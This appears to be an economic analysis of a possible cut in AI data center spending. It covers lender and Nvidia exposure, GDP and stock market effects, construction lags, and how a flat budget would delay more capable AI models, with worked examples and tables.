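Suppose a neocloud borrows $6 billion at 8% interest and must repay it in equal installments over five years, or about $1.5 billion a year. A customer pays it $2 billion a year and running costs are $0.4 billion, which leaves $1.6 billion, just enough to cover the loan payments. After three years the customer fails, and its replacement pays 40% less. The neocloud now has $0.8 billion a year to meet payments of $1.5 billion, and it still owes $2.7 billion. The lender will not get all its money back, even though the chips work as well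 as before and are fully rented.

If the first customer had failed during a shortage, the neocloud might have found a new tenant at the old rent, and the lender would have lost nothing. Lenders to neoclouds are therefore exposed to both the failure of a large customer and a fall in rents, which are likely to happen together.

Nvidia shares some of this risk. It has committed $102 billion to leases of cloud and data center capacity, $32 billion of it directly with neoclouds (Tunguz, 2026). In August, Tunguz (2026) counted $101 billion of Nvidia shareholdings in AI startups and neoclouds that buy its chips. Customers owed Nvidia $63 billion at that point and were taking about 60 days to pay, up from 45. In a slump, Nvidia could at the same time lose sales, the value of its shares in customers and some of the money it was owed. Its operating income of $77.5 billion in a single quarter would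 let it absorb large losses.

Nvidia may stop helping neoclouds before any slump arrives. Colette Kress, now its interim chief executive, said in November that the company would be "disciplined & selective in our support", and she wants operators to bring their own capital and buildings that already have power. Tunguz argues that less support for neoclouds would make Nvidia depend more on the hyperscalers, which are building chips to replace its own. The combined share of Nvidia's data center sales going to neoclouds, labs and other businesses had already slipped from 45.3% to 44.1% in a quarter, though a change that small could easily reverse.

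Oracle borrowed $43 billion in its last financial year, according to GlobalData. Its lenders would benefit if it chose to cut its capital spending, because it would need to borrow less, but they would suffer if it had to cut because a customer couldn't pay.

### Growth, imports and share prices

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. A data center in Texas counts as American investment, but statisticians subtract imported equipment because another country produced it. If a company spends $10 billion on the site, including $6 billion on imported servers, American GDP rises by $4 billion. If the company cancels the project, the United States loses that $4 billion of GDP, and exporters such as Taiwan and South Korea lose $6 billion in sales.

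Economic growth depends on how much spending changes. Suppose data center spending has reached 3% of American GDP, about what Apollo's consensus figures imply for the hyperscalers in 2027, and that 60% of it is spent on imports. The 60% is a guess, and the 3% is too high because it counts all the hyperscalers' spending as American.

| Spending in the following year | Effect on GDP growth before imports | After subtracting imports |
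|---|---|---|
| Rises 27% | +0.8 percentage points | +0.3 |
| Stays level | 0 | 0 |
| Falls 20% | −0.6 | −0.2 |

If spending stayed at its record $230 billion a quarter, it would add nothing to growth. An economy that had been getting 0.3 percentage points of growth a year from data centers would lose that contribution. The effect is modest, and a 20% fall in spending would not cause a recession on its own. Goldman Sachs judged in 2026 that AI's boost to the American economy was nearing its peak.

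The calculation leaves out some of the damage. Construction workers and engineers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts other businesses. Subtracting imports can also understate the loss of American income, since much of the price of a chip made in Taiwan goes to Nvidia as profit.

A cut could affect the economy more through share prices than through construction. A few technology companies make up an outsized part of the S&P 500, which many American households own through their savings. Shares in the Nasdaq 100 lost $1 trillion of value on October 30. If households cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, a fall of that size would reduce spending by $30 billion over the following year, or about 0.1% of American GDP. A fall ten times as large would reduce it by about 1% of GDP, several times the direct effect of the 20% cut. The three cents is an assumption, and the households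 that own most of the shares may not change their spending much.

Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, expects that a downturn at the technology companies would spread to the rest of the market. "If these tech companies sneeze, the rest of the market would catch pneumonia," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez. He did not estimate how large the effect would be, and it would depend on why the companies cut their spending. A company's shares might even rise if it had little to show for its spending and announced that it would keep more of its cash. In 2022, Meta's shareholders reacted badly to its plans to spend more.

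Companies short of cash might also make other cuts before they reduce spending on data centers. GlobalData says they may protect their balance sheets by cutting things such as dividends, buybacks and jobs. They have already cut most of their buybacks, so layoffs could come next, and these would affect different people than a cut in data centers would.

### What would get cheaper

A cut could offset part of the loss by making borrowing cheaper for other businesses. Tomic also warned that the technology companies' borrowing could raise other businesses' cost of capital, because both compete for the same lenders' money. The five companies' capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow by $31.8 billion in the latest quarter, and their dividends come to about $12 billion a quarter. If they cut capital spending by 19%, the group as a whole could pay for the rest, and for its dividends, from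 operating cash flow without borrowing. The companies would still be spending about $187 billion a quarter, more than the average of $163 billion in the previous two quarters.

If every company cut spending by the same 19%, Amazon would still have a gap and Microsoft would have a larger surplus. If a credit scare forced the cut and lenders had become nervous about everyone, other borrowers would benefit only modestly. A cut made in good times would lower their interest costs more reliably.

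Memory would probably get cheaper too. GlobalData warns that higher memory, server and energy costs could raise the prices of consumer electronics and delay cuts in interest rates. Weaker orders from hyperscalers would have the opposite effect, which would help the hyperscalers as well as anyone buying a phone or laptop. Microsoft estimates that higher component prices made up about 13% of its original spending plan for 2026. If those prices fell back all the way, it could spend that much less and still buy everything it had planned.

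Electricity demand would grow more slowly but would hardly fall, because the data centers already running would keep drawing power as long as they had customers. At about $32 billion per gigawatt, the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site, a $100 billion cut in construction would remove the need for about 3 GW of new supply. A utility that had built a power station for a canceled site could be left with the cost, and might try to recover it from its other customers unless the hyperscaler had guaranteed a minimum payment.

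### From an order to a working data center

A company decides how much to build long before the computers start work, because it first has to find a site, get permits and a power connection, put up the building and install the servers. At Meta's Louisiana site, the first lease comes about four years after the agreement with its partners. At El Paso, where construction had already begun, the gap is about two years. Both sites are unusually large, so a smaller one may take less time.

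Because of this lag, a cut would affect spending sooner than computing power. Suppose a hyperscaler announces in January 2027 that it will start no new sites. The buildings due to open that year are already half finished, and the company has probably ordered their servers. Capacity keeps rising through 2027 and perhaps most of 2028, and customers notice the missing sites only after that. If the company instead cancels servers for buildings that are nearly ready, capacity suffers within months and the company is left paying for empty buildings that earn nothing, so most managers would rather stop the next site.

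The lag also makes a mistaken cut hard to undo. A company that stops building in 2027 and changes its mind in 2028 may wait until 2030 for large new sites. It can rent capacity in the meantime, as Microsoft did after it pulled back in 2025, but only if other companies have kept building.

### A flat budget still adds computing power

Lower spending affects computing power differently from slower growth in spending. If spending growth fell from the 72% a year that Epoch AI measured to 20%, the slowdown would be severe, but the companies would still spend more every year.

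If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 45% a year, a company that spends the same amount every year buys 45% more computing power each year. It could cut its budget by 31% for one year and still buy as much as the year before, because 0.69 × 1.45 ≈ 1.

The table follows a hypothetical company that bought 100 units of computing power this year and now owns 170 in total. It covers the next two years and assumes that the company retires nothing and spends a constant share of its budget on chips.

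| Budget | Bought in the first year | Bought in the second year | Total owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 72% a year | 249 | 622 | 1,041 |
| Stays flat | 145 | 210 | 525 |
| Falls 20%, then stays flat | 116 | 168 | 454 |

With a flat budget, the company triples its computing power in two years. The 20% cut gives it 71 fewer units than the flat budget, which in turn gives it 516 fewer than continued rapid growth. For AI development, the end of growth therefore matters much more than a small cut afterwards, the event Bank of America asked its fund managers about.

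The result could be worse than the table suggests. Old servers wear out, and replacing them takes a rising share of a flat budget. The 45% also depends on chip makers releasing better products on time, and they might do so more slowly if their revenue stopped growing. Cheaper memory would improve the result.

### How much later AI would arrive

AI models improve when developers use more computing power or find methods that get more out of the same chips. Developers can also move chips from serving customers to research, though they would lose some revenue. If building slowed, better methods and reassigned chips could make up for some or all of the delay to more capable models.

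The length of the delay depends mostly on how fast methods improve. Suppose a future model needs the equivalent of 100 times today's computing power, and better methods currently triple what each chip achieves every year. Both numbers are invented for the example. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the combined growth is 7.5-fold a year, and developers reach the 100-fold target in 2.3 years. The next table shows what happens if spending goes flat and computing power grows only 45% a year.

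| What happens to better methods | Yearly gain from methods | Time needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| They continue as before | 3-fold | 3.1 years | about 10 months |
| They slow as much as computing power does | 1.6-fold | 5.6 years | over 3 years |
| AI speeds up the research | 5-fold | 2.3 years | almost none |

Under the assumption in the first row, methods come from clever people, who will have ideas even without new data centers. Under the second, researchers find out which ideas work by running large experiments, so fewer new chips mean fewer discoveries. Under the third, AI systems do enough of the research to make up for the missing chips. But these systems also need chips to run on, so they would compete with the experiments for them.

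All three delays are somewhat too long, because computing power keeps growing faster than 45% for the first few years after a budget goes flat (see the previous table), and data centers already under construction would still open. A cut announced early in 2027 would therefore have little effect on the models released that year. Its effect would be largest around the end of the decade, and by then the companies might well have started building again.
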